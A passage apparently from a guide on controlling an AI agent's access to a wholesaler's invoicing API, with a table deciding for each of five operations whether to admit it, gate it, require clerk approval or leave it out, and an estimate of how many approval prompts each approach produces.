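Comparing responses also can't reveal a new effect that doesn't alter the responses, so for operations that change something, the operator should repeat the before-and-after comparison in the test account. Running it weekly takes few resources. The importer should suspend a tool and require new approval if its effects, the hosts it contacts or the rights it needs have changed.

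### Decisions for the invoicing API

The wholesaler can now decide on each of the five operations. The decisions below assume that the trial calls in the test account went as expected and that a clerk uses the agent for everyday billing:

| Operation | Decision | Reason | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /invoices` | Admit | It changed nothing in the test account, and clerks may read all invoices anyway | A trial call that changes something, or a new input that sends the list elsewhere |
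| `POST /invoices/{id}/refunds` | Admit with a gate | The gate can check the amount and hold refunds above 500 euros for a manager | A full refund that pays more than the gate calculates, such as late fees: hold all full refunds until somebody corrects the check |
| `GET /invoices/{id}/remind` | Require the clerk's approval | It emails a customer, nobody can recall the email, and no document limits the number of reminders | A rule from the wholesaler, such as one reminder per invoice per week: replace the approval with a gate |
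| `POST /exports` | Admit with a gate | The gate allows only addresses on the wholesaler's own list, such as the accountant's | A copy that arrives at any other address, or a service that lets callers change the destination afterwards: leave it out |
| `DELETE /customers/{id}` | Leave out | The API can't restore a customer, and clerks rarely need to delete one | A working restore operation, and a test showing that the customer's invoices survive: require a manager's approval |

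The refund gate must also hold any call whose outcome is unknown after a timeout. If the vendor adds an idempotency key, the executor can repeat these calls safely and the manager gets fewer approval requests. The wholesaler still has to decide whether two refunds of 300 euros on one invoice count as one refund of 600 euros.

On a hypothetical busy day, the agent makes 40 refunds, two of them above 500 euros, sends ten reminders, and exports data to the accountant three times. A host that prompts before every call not labeled safe would interrupt the clerk 53 times. With the decisions in the table, the clerk gets ten prompts, all for reminders, and the manager gets two. If the clerk starts confirming reminders without reading them, a weekly limit in the gate would protect customers better than the prompts.
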